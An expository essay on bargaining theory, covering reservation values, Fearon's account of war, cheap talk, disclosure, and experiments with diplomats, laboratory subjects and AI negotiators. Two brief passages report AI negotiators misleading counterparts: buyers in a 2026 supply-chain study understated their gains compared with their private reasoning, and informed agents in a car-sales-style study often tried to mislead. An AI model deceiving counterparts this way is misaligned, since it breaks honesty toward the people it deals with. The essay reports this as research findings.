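# How Full Disclosure of Reservation Values Invites Exploitation in Bargaining

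## Reservation values, the bargaining range and why hidden information can lead to war

A reservation value is the worst deal that a party to a negotiation would still accept rather than walk away or fight. For someone selling a house it is the lowest price she would take, for the buyer the highest price he would pay, and for a government in a territorial dispute the smallest share of the land it would settle for without going to war. Negotiators also call it a walk-away point or a limit, and they usually keep it secret. Secrecy is costly. Two sides that misjudge each other's limits can miss a deal that both would have preferred and end up with a strike, a lawsuit or a war. But openness has a price as well, since a party that reveals its limit gives the other side something to use against it. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) lists this fear of exploitation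 as one of two main reasons why real agreements fall short of the best available ones. (The other is that people find it hard to work out the best deal even when they have all the facts.)

### A dispute over a prize of 100

Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One side, the proposer, makes the other, the responder, a take-it-or-leave-it offer of some share of the territory. If the responder accepts, they divide the territory on those terms. If it refuses, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and the war costs each side 10 whoever wins. Both sides care only about what they get on average, so a 30% chance of winning 100 is worth 30 to them.

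The responder's army is either weak or strong. A weak responder wins the war 30% of the time and a strong one 60% of the time. War is therefore worth 30 − 10 = 20 to a weak responder and 60 − 10 = 50 to a strong one. These are their reservation values, the smallest shares they will accept instead of fighting.

The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal. Against a weak responder, the proposer wins 70% of the time, so war is worth 60 to the proposer and 20 to the responder. Against a strong responder, war is worth 30 to the proposer and 50 to the responder. Both pairs add up to 80 because war destroys 20, which the two sides can save by settling. If the responder is weak, the proposer can give away up to 40 and be no worse off than if it fought. Giving the responder anything from 20 to 40 is then at least as good as war for both sides, and anything strictly in between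 is better for both. This set of deals is the bargaining range.

| | Weak responder | Strong responder |
|---|---|---|
| Responder's chance of winning | 30% | 60% |
| Responder's reservation value | 20 | 50 |
| Value of war to the proposer | 60 | 30 |
| Bargaining range (responder's share) | 20 to 40 | 50 to 70 |

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) proved that a bargaining range exists under quite broad conditions. In the simple case of the example, its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. He assumed that there is a true probability of each side winning, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The last assumption looks the most doubtful, since some prizes cannot be shared, such as the Spanish throne, which was the subject of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that states can usually compensate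 each other with money or concessions on other issues, and that where they cannot, the obstacle tends to be domestic politics rather than the thing in dispute.

### How not knowing leads to war

If the proposer in the example knew whether the responder was weak or strong, the two would not go to war. The proposer would offer 20 to a weak responder and 50 to a strong one. Each would accept, but would get no more than its reservation value.

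Now suppose the responder's strength is private information, a fact about itself that the other side does not know. Game theorists call each possible version of a party's private information a type. The responder here has two types, weak and strong. It knows which one it is, but the proposer knows only how likely each is. Zamir (2008), in *Bayesian Games*, traces the idea of types to the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (1967) laid out a general theory for players who are unsure of one another's payoffs but can assign probabilities to them.

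The proposer has two sensible offers, 50 and 20. If it offers 50, both types accept and it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 20, a weak responder accepts and the proposer keeps 80, but a strong responder refuses, and war leaves the proposer with 30. An offer between 20 and 50 gives a weak responder more than it needs, and a strong one still refuses.

Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains the proposer 30 if the responder is weak and loses 20 if the responder is strong. It does better on average whenever the chance of a strong responder is below 60%. If that chance is 40%, the low offer yields an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60, compared with 50 from the safe offer. A rational proposer therefore makes the low offer, and war follows 40% of the time. Each war leaves the responder with 50 and the proposer with 30, when they could have agreed on, say, 60 and 40.

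The general rule takes one more step. Measure everything as a fraction of the prize, and write pW and pS for the weak and the strong responder's chance of winning, c1 for the proposer's cost of war and c2 for the responder's. The low offer saves the proposer pS − pW when the responder is weak. When the responder is strong, it costs the proposer c1 + c2, everything that the war destroys. The proposer therefore risks war if the chance of a strong responder is below

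(pS − pW) / (pS − pW + c1 + c2).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 60%. The result comes from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton restate it in this form for agents that can prove facts about themselves. The threshold is lower when war is more destructive. If fighting destroyed 30 for each side instead of 10, the threshold would fall to one third, and a proposer that put the chance of a strong responder at 40% would offer enough for a strong responder to accept.

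When only strong responders refuse 20, the proposer would want to raise its offer after a refusal, because it would rather give up half the prize than fight for 30. But if refusing 20 reliably brought an offer of 50, weak responders would refuse too, and a refusal would no longer reveal the responder's strength. Slantchev and Tarar add that with more than two types, a refusal often leaves the proposer hoping that it does not face the strongest one. In one of their cases, the responder's chance of winning is 25%, 50% or 75%, and the costs are as above. A proposer that assigns a one-in-three probability to the middle type and less than 40% to the strongest opens with the lowest offer. After a refusal, it would still prefer the middle offer to the top one, and so would risk war again. They also show that if the proposer can always reopen talks and the responder cannot fight without the proposer's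 consent, there is no war, but the proposer concedes nothing because it can stall for ever. The "final" offer in the model represents a dissatisfied party's ability to stop talking at some point and attack.

A different bargaining procedure might still do better than a single offer. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) asked what any procedure could achieve if each side remains free to reject the result and fight. If the sides know the odds of victory and are unsure only about each other's costs, as in Fearon's model, they can avoid war by dividing the prize according to the odds. A responder that everyone expects to win 45% of the time gets 45% of the prize, and neither side can gain by fighting, however low its costs. But Fey and Ramsay proved that when the sides' strength is hidden and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure carries some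 risk of war.

The running example shows why. A strong responder accepts nothing below 50. If a procedure never led to war, a weak responder could copy a strong one at no risk, so it would have to do equally well. Both types would get at least 50, leaving the proposer at most 50. But war is worth 60 to the proposer against a weak responder and 30 against a strong one, which averages more than 50 when the chance of a strong responder is below one third. No procedure can guarantee peace in that case. When the chance is 40%, war is worth only 48 to the proposer, and an arbitrator could satisfy everyone by suggesting an even split. War still happens in this case because a proposer with the power to make a final offer does better, on average, by risking it.

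### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon argues that ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because the parties could remedy it. The responder has the missing fact, and the two sides lose a combined 20 whenever they fight. We therefore also need to explain why the responder doesn't share that information.

The same question arises when both sides expect to win, which many historians have offered as a cause of war. In a version of Fearon's example, two states dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each is certain of victory. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. Fearon borrows an argument from Harsanyi that two fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate of the odds, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other does not. If they pooled what they know, they would agree on the odds and there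 would again be a bargaining range. Lack of information therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Fearon argues that the cause must be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". He notes that scholars of lawsuits made the same change when they stopped explaining trials by the two sides' conflicting forecasts and began asking what private knowledge lay behind them.

Besides hidden information, Fearon's other main explanation for war between rational parties is that one side may be unable to commit, meaning that it cannot bind itself in advance to an action it might later prefer not to take. A rising power, for example, may promise restraint that nobody expects it to show once it is strong. This problem can arise even when neither side has any secrets.

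### Why talk does not help

Asking the responder whether it is strong doesn't help the proposer, because a weak responder gains by lying. If the proposer believed the answer, it would offer 50 to a responder that claimed to be strong and 20 to one that admitted it was weak. Every responder would therefore claim to be strong, and the claim would carry no information. The proposer would still face a 40% chance of a strong responder and would still offer 20.

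Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements like these, which anyone can make freely and nobody can check. Fearon studied his own model's equilibria, meaning situations in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Setting aside those in which the proposer picks its offer at random, he proved that the proposer makes the same demand whatever the other side announces, and that war is exactly as likely as if nobody had spoken. The proof covers a single encounter over one prize. Fearon allows that cheap talk can matter in some other kinds of bargaining, and that parties who meet often enough may build a reputation worth protecting.

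Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where leaders knew that Russia would have had reason to say the same thing if it were bluffing. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

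Buyers and sellers have the same incentive, and so do AI systems that bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied language models trading in a simulated supply chain and compared the buyers' messages to the other side with their private reasoning. The buyers repeatedly presented terms as barely acceptable when their private reasoning showed a substantial gain.

When words do not convince an opponent, a state can send a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leaders' political standing on a threat. The signal works only if a weak state would be reluctant to send it, and very often the danger of having to fight is the deterrent. A strong state may therefore have to run a real risk of war to show that it is strong, and Fearon points out that costly signals can even make war more likely.

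The remaining option is verifiable disclosure, which means revealing information in a form that the other side can check, so that nobody can fake it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's definition, a party may name any set of types that it is able to reveal, provided that the set includes its true type. A weak responder can admit that it is weak or say "weak or strong", which amounts to silence, but it cannot say "strong". In their example, the responder proves how strong it is by letting inspectors assess its army. In the published version of the paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), they suggest that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible to one another.

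Proof avoids the problem with talk because a weak responder cannot copy a strong one's proof. A strong responder that opened its bases would receive an offer of 50 and accept it, and the two sides would save the 20 that war destroys. States seldom open their bases, partly because they fear showing an enemy where to strike, and sellers do not show buyers the lowest price they would take. What would a party lose by proving its type?

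## Why a known limit lets the other side take the whole gain

If the proposer knows the responder's reservation value and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the responder gets only its reservation value, and the proposer keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the proposer knows the limit but can't make a final offer, it may have to share that gain. If it can make a final offer but has to guess the limit, it will sometimes offer more than it needs to and sometimes offer too little and start a war.

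### From the limit to the offer

A strong responder would get 50 from war. It can only accept a final offer or fight, so it accepts anything above 50 and fights if the offer is below 50. The proposer can predict this. No offer above 50 can be its best, because the responder would also accept a slightly lower one, such as 52 or 51 instead of 55. An offer below 50 leads to war, which is worth 30 to the proposer. The proposer therefore does best by offering exactly 50, which leaves it with the other 50.

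At exactly 50, the responder gains nothing by accepting and could just as well refuse. In *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides on microeconomic theory, Osborne (2018) shows that an equilibrium exists only if the responder accepts. If the responder refused at its limit, the proposer would have no best offer, because it could always do better by slightly lowering any offer above the limit. In practice, the proposer could offer a penny above the limit to give the responder a reason to accept. The same reasoning applies to the ultimatum game, where two people divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder's limit is zero, so the proposer keeps the whole sum. If refusing instead gave the responder some amount v, the proposer would offer exactly v.

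In Fearon's version, one state seizes as much of the disputed territory as it likes instead of making an offer, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. When neither has private information, the first state takes land up to the point where its rival is only just willing to accept the loss. In the running example, it would take 80 from a weak responder and 50 from a strong one. A state therefore has the power to make a final offer whenever it can act first and leave its rival to choose between submitting and fighting, even if no negotiating rules give it that power.

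Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, describe the same problem in markets and politics. A buyer who reveals what a product is worth to her before the seller names a final price will pay exactly that. A customer who tells a monopoly insurer everything about her risks gets a contract she is only just willing to sign. The problem can also arise when neither side pays the other. Suppose a committee would ideally spend 30 on a project, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and can only approve or veto an agency's proposal. If a veto means spending nothing, the committee will approve anything up to 60. An agency that wants the largest possible budget and knows the committee's ideal will propose 60, which leaves the committee no better off than if it had spent nothing.

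### Who gains when the responder discloses

Suppose first that the chance of a strong responder is 40%. Without disclosure, the proposer risks war by offering 20 and averages 60. If the responder proves its type, each type settles for its limit and the proposer averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. Disclosure leaves the responder's payoff unchanged at 20 if it is weak and 50 if it is strong, although the strong type now gets its 50 through a settlement instead of war.

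Disclosure has ended the wars, and the proposer has taken the entire benefit. This partly answers Fearon's question of why parties don't share what they know. A strong responder could prevent the war by opening its bases to inspection, but it would gain nothing by doing so. If the inspection harmed it even slightly, it would rather fight.

If the chance of a strong responder rises to 70%, above the 60% threshold, the proposer no longer risks war and offers 50 to everyone. A weak responder accepts 50 although it would have settled for 20. The difference of 30 is its information rent, the extra gain a party gets because the other side does not know its reservation value. A weak responder that disclosed would lose all of it. Since there would be no war even without disclosure, disclosing would only transfer value from the responder to the proposer. The proposer's average would rise from 50 to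 59, and the responder's average across both types would fall from 50 to 41.

Shoppers earn the same kind of rent. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) gives an example, rescaled here, in which a buyer's valuation of a product is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and a single seller with no costs sets the price. If the seller doesn't know the valuation, it charges 50 and sells half the time, for an average profit of 25. A buyer who values the product at 80 keeps a rent of 30. If the seller knew every valuation, it would charge each buyer her exact valuation, always make a sale and average 50, while buyers would keep nothing. Half of the seller's extra 25 comes from sales that it previously missed, which correspond to the wars in the running example, and half comes from the buyers' lost rents. The paper proves that when a buyer can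 reveal either her exact valuation or nothing, no equilibrium leaves her better off than a market without disclosure, although vaguer evidence can help her.

With three types, disclosure can end a war and destroy a rent at the same time. Add a middle type of responder that wins 45% of the time. Its limit is 45 − 10 = 35, and war against it is worth 45 to the proposer. If all three types are equally likely, the proposer's options are as follows:

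- Offering 20 satisfies only the weak type and yields (80 + 45 + 30) / 3, or about 51.7.
- Offering 35 satisfies the weak and middle types and yields (65 + 65 + 30) / 3, or about 53.3.
- Offering 50 satisfies everyone and yields 50.

The proposer offers 35. The weak type gets 15 more than its limit, the middle type gets exactly its limit, and the strong type fights. If every type disclosed its limit, there would be no war and the proposer would average (80 + 65 + 50) / 3 = 65. The weak type would lose its extra 15, and the strong type would still get 50.

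| Chance of each type | Offer without disclosure | Proposer's average, before and after disclosure | Weak responder gets | Middle responder gets | Strong responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% weak, 40% strong | 20 (strong type fights) | 60 → 68 | 20 → 20 | – | 50 → 50 |
| 30% weak, 70% strong | 50 (no war) | 50 → 59 | 50 → 20 | – | 50 → 50 |
| One third each | 35 (strong type fights) | 53.3 → 65 | 35 → 20 | 35 → 35 | 50 → 50 |

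Whatever the numbers, no type of responder gains by disclosing everything to a party that can make a final offer. A responder that does so gets exactly its limit, and one that stays silent gets at least that much because it can always fight. Whether a weak responder could keep hiding once strong ones began to disclose is a separate question, since its silence might then reveal that it is weak.

### When the responder can make offers too

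All these results assume that the proposer makes the final offer. If the responder could refuse and make a final offer of its own, it would take the whole gain instead. Osborne's slides show this for an ultimatum game in which the second player may make one counteroffer and delay does not reduce either player's payoff. She rejects anything less than the whole sum, then demands all of it. In the running example, a strong responder making the final offer would demand 70, the most the proposer would give up to avoid war.

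Suppose the proposer makes the final offer with probability q and the responder makes it otherwise. A strong responder with a known limit gets 50 in the first case and 70 in the second, for an average of 70 − 20q. Each rise of ten percentage points in q lowers this average by 2. In this sense, a known limit harms its owner in proportion to the other side's power to make final offers. If each side is equally likely to make the final offer, a strong responder averages 60, which is 10 more than it gets by fighting, so it has its own reason to prove its strength.

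John Nash also arrived at an even division, but without specifying who makes offers. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each with "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", and asked what each could reasonably expect. He required that they never settle on one deal if another would be better for both, that they do equally well when their positions are symmetrical, and that ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway make no difference. He proved that the only solution satisfying these conditions is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

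If a strong responder gets 60, each side gains 10 compared with war, and the product of the gains is 100. If it gets 55, the gains are 5 and 15, and the product is 75. An even split of the gains gives the largest product here because both sides value each unit of territory equally. For the same reason, Nash found that bargainers who can pay each other in money should each make the same profit. His 1950 solution covers only cases in which neither side can hurt the other without its consent, so the outcome without a deal is fixed. It does not cover a party that can choose what to threaten.

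An even split gives a weak responder 30. That is more than the 20 it would get from a proposer who makes the final offer, but much less than the 50 it would get from a proposer who believed it was strong. Even if it captured its entire bargaining range, it would get only 40. More bargaining power therefore reduces what a weak responder loses by disclosing in the 70% case, but cannot eliminate the loss.

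Real negotiations seldom have a fixed last round. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two sides take turns to make offers for as long as they like. They have a reason to settle because delay is costly: a payoff of 1 is worth only d if it arrives one round later, where d is between 0 and 1. Say that whoever is making an offer can expect a share x. If the other side refuses, it will be the one making an offer in the next round and can expect x then, which is worth dx now. The first side must therefore offer dx and keeps 1 − dx. Setting x = 1 − dx gives

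x = 1 / (1 + d).

If d, the fraction of the gain's value that remains after a refusal, is zero, refusing destroys everything and the first side keeps the whole gain, as in the ultimatum game. If d is 0.5, the first side keeps two thirds. At 0.9 it keeps about 53%, and its share approaches a half as d approaches 1. These shares apply when the two sides are equally patient. In the general formula in Osborne's slides, a first proposer with a d of 0.95 gets about 69% when its opponent's d is 0.9. A party that reveals it is in a hurry can therefore get a worse deal even if nobody knows its limit.

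### War by accident and war by choice

The effect of a known limit in Rubinstein's game depends on how a war would start. Suppose each refusal carries a chance a that the talks will collapse into a war neither side chose. Osborne's equations imply that the first proposer then takes a fraction 1 / (2 − a) of the gain from avoiding war. If a is 1, every refusal means war and the proposer takes the whole gain. When a is small, the two sides split the gain almost evenly, so a weak responder gets about 30 and a strong one about 60. Because war might happen, anything that makes it more attractive to the responder improves the responder's settlement. If the responder's cost of war fell by 1, it would get half a unit more. If a better chance of winning made war worth 1 more to the responder, it would get a full unit more, because war would also be worth 1 less to the proposer.

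Now suppose that the talks can't collapse by accident and war starts only if one side chooses it. A side that would do better continuing to talk has no reason to fight, so its threat to fight isn't credible. Economists call this the outside-option principle. Abreu and Manea (2025) state in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* that an option to leave changes the usual division only if it improves its owner's payoff, and then the owner gets exactly what the option is worth.

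Suppose, in the running example, that both sides are equally patient, rounds follow one another quickly, and neither enjoys the territory until they settle. Without the option of war, they would split it equally. A strong responder would get 50 from fighting, which is no more than half, so it still gets 50 from bargaining. An even stronger responder that won 80% of the time would have a limit of 70 and would get exactly 70. The proposer would keep all of the 20 saved by avoiding war, just as if it had made a final offer. A weak responder's limit of 20 doesn't matter because it would never fight when it could get more by talking. But the proposer can also go to war, and war against a weak responder is worth 60 to it, which is more than half, so the proposer gets 60 and the weak responder gets 40.

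| What happens once both sides know the limits | Weak responder gets | Strong responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer makes a final offer | 20 | 50 |
| They take turns, and each refusal carries a small risk of accidental war | 30 | 60 |
| They take turns, and war starts only if a side chooses it | 40 | 50 |
| The responder makes a final offer | 40 | 70 |

Even when the proposer no longer has the last word, a strong responder therefore does not always gain from proving its strength. It gains if the two sides split the difference, but may gain nothing if it has to rely on threatening to walk out. Two mobilised armies facing each other are more like the case of accidental war, while a house sale is more like that of a deliberate walkout.

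These figures are rough guides at best. Osborne notes that if a party can also walk out immediately after the other side rejects its offer, the game has several equilibria with different divisions. In the laboratory, Kahn and Munighan (1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the risk of termination and who moved first for *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, and their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions.

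### When both limits are known

In the running example, the responder knows the proposer's limit from the start because it knows its own strength and both sides' costs. The proposer does not know even its own limit, because what it would get from war depends on the responder's strength. When the responder proves its strength, the proposer learns both limits.

The proposer may have secrets too. Suppose its cost of war is equally likely to be 2 or 10, only the proposer knows which, and the responder has proved itself strong. If the proposer makes the final offer, it offers 50 whatever its cost is. Learning that cost would not help the responder, which can only accept or fight, unless it could commit in advance to refusing low offers.

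If the responder makes the final offer instead, the proposer can gain by keeping its cost secret. A proposer with a cost of 2 will concede up to 62, and one with a cost of 10 up to 70. Demanding 70 would lead to war half the time and give the responder an average of 60, so the responder asks for 62, which either proposer would accept. A proposer with the higher cost then keeps an information rent of 8, which it would lose by disclosing. An agreement that both sides will reveal their limits may therefore be lopsided even if it looks fair, because a side can exploit what it learns only if it has some power to make offers.

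Experiments with AI negotiators show how much this power can matter. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of the language model GPT-5.1 bargain over a single good, with each side knowing both limits. With one offer and one reply, sellers took 97.3% of the gain in completed deals when they made the offer and 0.4% when they could only reply. When the two sides could exchange up to six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%.

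Even full knowledge of everyone's limits may not settle the price when a party can turn to someone else. Suppose a seller can deal with one of two buyers, who value her product at 100 and 60, and everyone knows this. Abreu and Manea prove that any price from 50 to 100 is possible if the players are very patient and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Under the outside-option principle, the price would be about 60, paid by the first buyer, because the seller could get nearly that much from the second and 60 is more than half of 100. The price can instead fall towards 50 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after talks break down, because the two buyers then hardly compete. It can approach 100 if the first buyer expects that refusing an offer will send the seller into a long and fruitless negotiation with the second.

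Disclosure can be an advantage when the parties making the offers compete. Ali and colleagues, in their work on personalised pricing, also consider two sellers with different products and a buyer who can show either of them evidence of what she prefers. A buyer who is nearly indifferent between the products gains by proving it, because each seller then has to cut its price to win her. A buyer with a strong preference stays silent, and the sellers infer this preference from her silence. Under fairly standard assumptions about how tastes vary, she still pays less than she would if disclosure were impossible.

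## What happened when limits were known: diplomats, laboratory subjects and AI negotiators

Some bargainers who knew their opponent's limit took almost the whole gain, as the theory predicts for a party with the final offer. Others knew the limit exactly and still split the gain evenly, or did worse than they would have without the information.

### The Washington Naval Conference

The best-known diplomatic example is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy negotiated limits on their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan wanted a ratio of 5-5-3.5 with the United States and Britain, or 70% of American strength. The Americans and the British demanded 5-5-3, or 60%. Naval officers in both Japan and the United States thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

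During the conference the Cipher Bureau, a small American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. Yardley later printed the most important one, dated 28 November 1921, in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931). In it, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and America. They could fall back to a ratio of 10 to 6.5 if they had to and, as a last resort, to 10 to 6, in which case they should seek a freeze on Pacific fortifications. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, held out for 10 to 6, which is the same as 5-5-3, and Japan accepted in December. The treaty also included the freeze.

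Official historians disagree about how much the telegrams mattered. *Yardley and Yap*, a short history note from the US National Security Agency, credits the Cipher Bureau with enabling the United States to out-negotiate Japan. Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, which the agency's own history centre published, agrees that the intelligence helped American negotiators force Japan down to 5-5-3. But he thinks they might have secured that ratio anyway, since the United States and Britain both demanded it from strong positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's breaking point without reading any telegrams.

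Ferris also argues that Japan did well out of the naval treaty. It was the weakest of the three main naval powers, would have fallen much further behind in a building race, and scrapped far fewer ships than Britain or the United States. If he is right, the floor in Tokyo's telegrams was probably higher than Japan's true reservation value. The Americans got every concession Tokyo had authorised, but Japan might have conceded more rather than have no treaty.

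The Cipher Bureau also helped in a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where several undersea cables met. Japan held the island under a League of Nations mandate, and the United States wanted at least partial control of the cable to Guam. According to the NSA note, the telegrams showed that Japan was eager to settle as long as the Americans respected its mandate, and that it was beginning to lose British and French support. Hughes pressed his case, and in February 1922 the United States recognised the mandate and got the control it wanted over the cable.

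Knowing the other side's position helps little if there is no bargaining range. At a second naval conference, in Geneva in 1927, British codebreakers could read the main American and Japanese codes. The talks still collapsed, Ferris explains, because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match.

### Experiments with people

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan tested what happens when only one bargainer knows certain facts. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Roth and Murnighan varied whether each player knew both prizes or only their own.

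Pairs tended to split the tickets about evenly when the player with the $5 prize did not know that the other player's prize was $20. When that player did know, many pairs moved towards giving the $5 player 80 tickets, which would make each side's chance worth $4. On average, the $20 player's share of the tickets in completed deals fell to about a third. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes mattered much less.

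Both players knew each other's limits from the start, since either should have preferred one ticket to none. The $5 player then learned how large the other's prize was, which gave them an argument about fairness. A party can therefore lose by revealing how much it gains from a deal, even if everyone already knows the worst deal it would accept.

Openness can also make an opponent gentler. In *When an Adversary Is Caught Telling the Truth* (2000), Paese and Gilin studied negotiators whose opponents had truthfully told them about their alternative to a deal. The participants tended to reciprocate by demanding less and being more honest about their own alternatives, whereas a purely selfish negotiator would have used the information to drive a harder bargain.

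The ultimatum game, where the responder's monetary limit is zero, looks like the hardest case for the theory to explain. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled results from 37 papers. Proposers offered about 40% of the money on average, and responders refused about one offer in six.

But those refusals mean that many responders' limits are above zero. Someone who would rather have nothing than accept 20 out of 100 has a reservation value above 20, once we count the satisfaction of punishing a stingy offer. The proposer doesn't know how far above 20 it is, and may offer 40 to be safe. Forsythe and colleagues tested this in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994) by removing the responder's right to refuse. Proposers then gave away much less, although many still gave something. So offers in ultimatum games reflect both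 real generosity and caution about a limit the proposer can't see.

### AI negotiators with a final offer

Researchers can give each AI negotiator an exact monetary limit and control who sees it. Besides GPT-5.1, Erdogan and colleagues tested nine language models, each against a copy of itself. They compared negotiations where both agents knew both limits with ones where each agent knew only its own limit and that some profitable price existed.

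With one offer and one reply, full information helped GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer and hurt those who could only reply. Sellers who made the offer took 97.3% of the gain when both limits were known, compared with 68.8% when they had less information. Sellers who could only reply got 0.4% when both limits were known, down from 27.4% with less information.

In a further condition, only the seller knew the exact limits. When the seller made the single offer, sellers earned more than in the less informed condition for all ten models. When the buyer made it, sellers earned no more, and sometimes less, for nine of the ten. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer in this condition also knew less and could not be sure that a profitable price existed. It still supports the theory's claim that a known limit is dangerous mainly when the person who knows it can make a final offer.

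Longer talks should not have changed this. In the six-message version, the last message could only accept or reject the standing offer, so the side that opened also made the final offer, in the fifth message. The rules did not penalize delay, so a fully rational opener could have waited until then and taken nearly everything.

When both limits were known, most of the models split the gain more evenly with six messages than with two. Erdogan and colleagues scored deals from 0, when one side took the whole gain, to 1, when the two sides split it evenly. (A 90–10 split scores 0.36.) The four extra messages raised the average score of completed deals from 0.06 to 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7, from xAI, was the clear exception. Even with six messages, its sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they opened and 17.4% when they did not.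 Grok 4.3, also from xAI, did move towards an even split.

Full information also made agreement more likely. Grok 4.7's six-message talks ended in a deal 80% of the time when the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, and every time when they knew both limits. But the average score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Disclosure has the same two effects in the running example.

Which effect matters more depends partly on how much there is to divide. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models with one another and scored failed talks as zero. When there was little to divide, full information raised the average score for every pair because it prevented so many failures. When there was a lot to divide, it lowered the average score for all three pairs that included GPT-5.1.

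GPT-5.1 also seems to have made some use of the deadline. With both limits known, it made an offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 negotiations with itself, and in 13 of those it demanded more than it had before. With less information, it made a fifth-message offer in only 5 of 30 and raised its demand in 2 of those. These numbers are small, and the information also changed which negotiations reached a fifth message.

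### When the uninformed side did better

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that when only one side knew the other's limit, the side that did not know got the better price, which is the opposite of what the theory seems to predict.

Five AI models each bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller named a price at the same moment and sent a message. As soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. An uninformed agent knew only the range of the other side's limit. Each model completed 80 trials in each of four conditions: both sides knew the other's limit, only the buyer did, only the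 seller did, or neither did.

The table shows the average share of the available gain, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share: both informed | Buyer's share: only the seller informed | Seller's share: both informed | Seller's share: only the buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 48.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 43.6% | 63.6% |
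| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 42.6% | 64.3% |

Buyers and sellers both did better when they were the uninformed side, although the effect on Qwen3.5-9B's buyers was tiny. Knowing the other side's limit could even hurt a negotiator. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller averaged 47.3% when neither side knew the other's limit, but only 28.7% when only the seller knew.

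Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute much of this to anchoring, in which the opening offer pulls the final price towards it. If a seller of rice will accept no less than $1.80, a buyer that knows this has little reason to offer less. Buyers that knew only the range typically opened about a fifth of the way up from its low end, which here would be roughly $1.38, without realising that the seller could never accept. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the seller's limit in 66% of trials, and uninformed sellers opened beyond the buyer's in 71%. When both sides knew the limits, 5–7% of openings did so. Uninformed agents then conceded more than informed ones, but usually still finished with a better price because their opening offers were so extreme.

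The informed agents also opened a little less aggressively and gave up more than agents in the condition where both sides knew the limits. By the end, informed sellers were asking for 13% less of the gain and informed buyers for 21% less. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a good deal exists may make an agent willing to settle. They compare the other side's ignorance to Thomas Schelling's idea that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because an agent that doesn't know its demand is impossible may hold to it as if it had committed itself.

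When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations and left only the prices, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage and uninformed sellers kept nearly all of theirs, so the effect did not come mainly from talk. The informed agents had often tried to mislead the other side, but this did not earn them a better price. A language model judge scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

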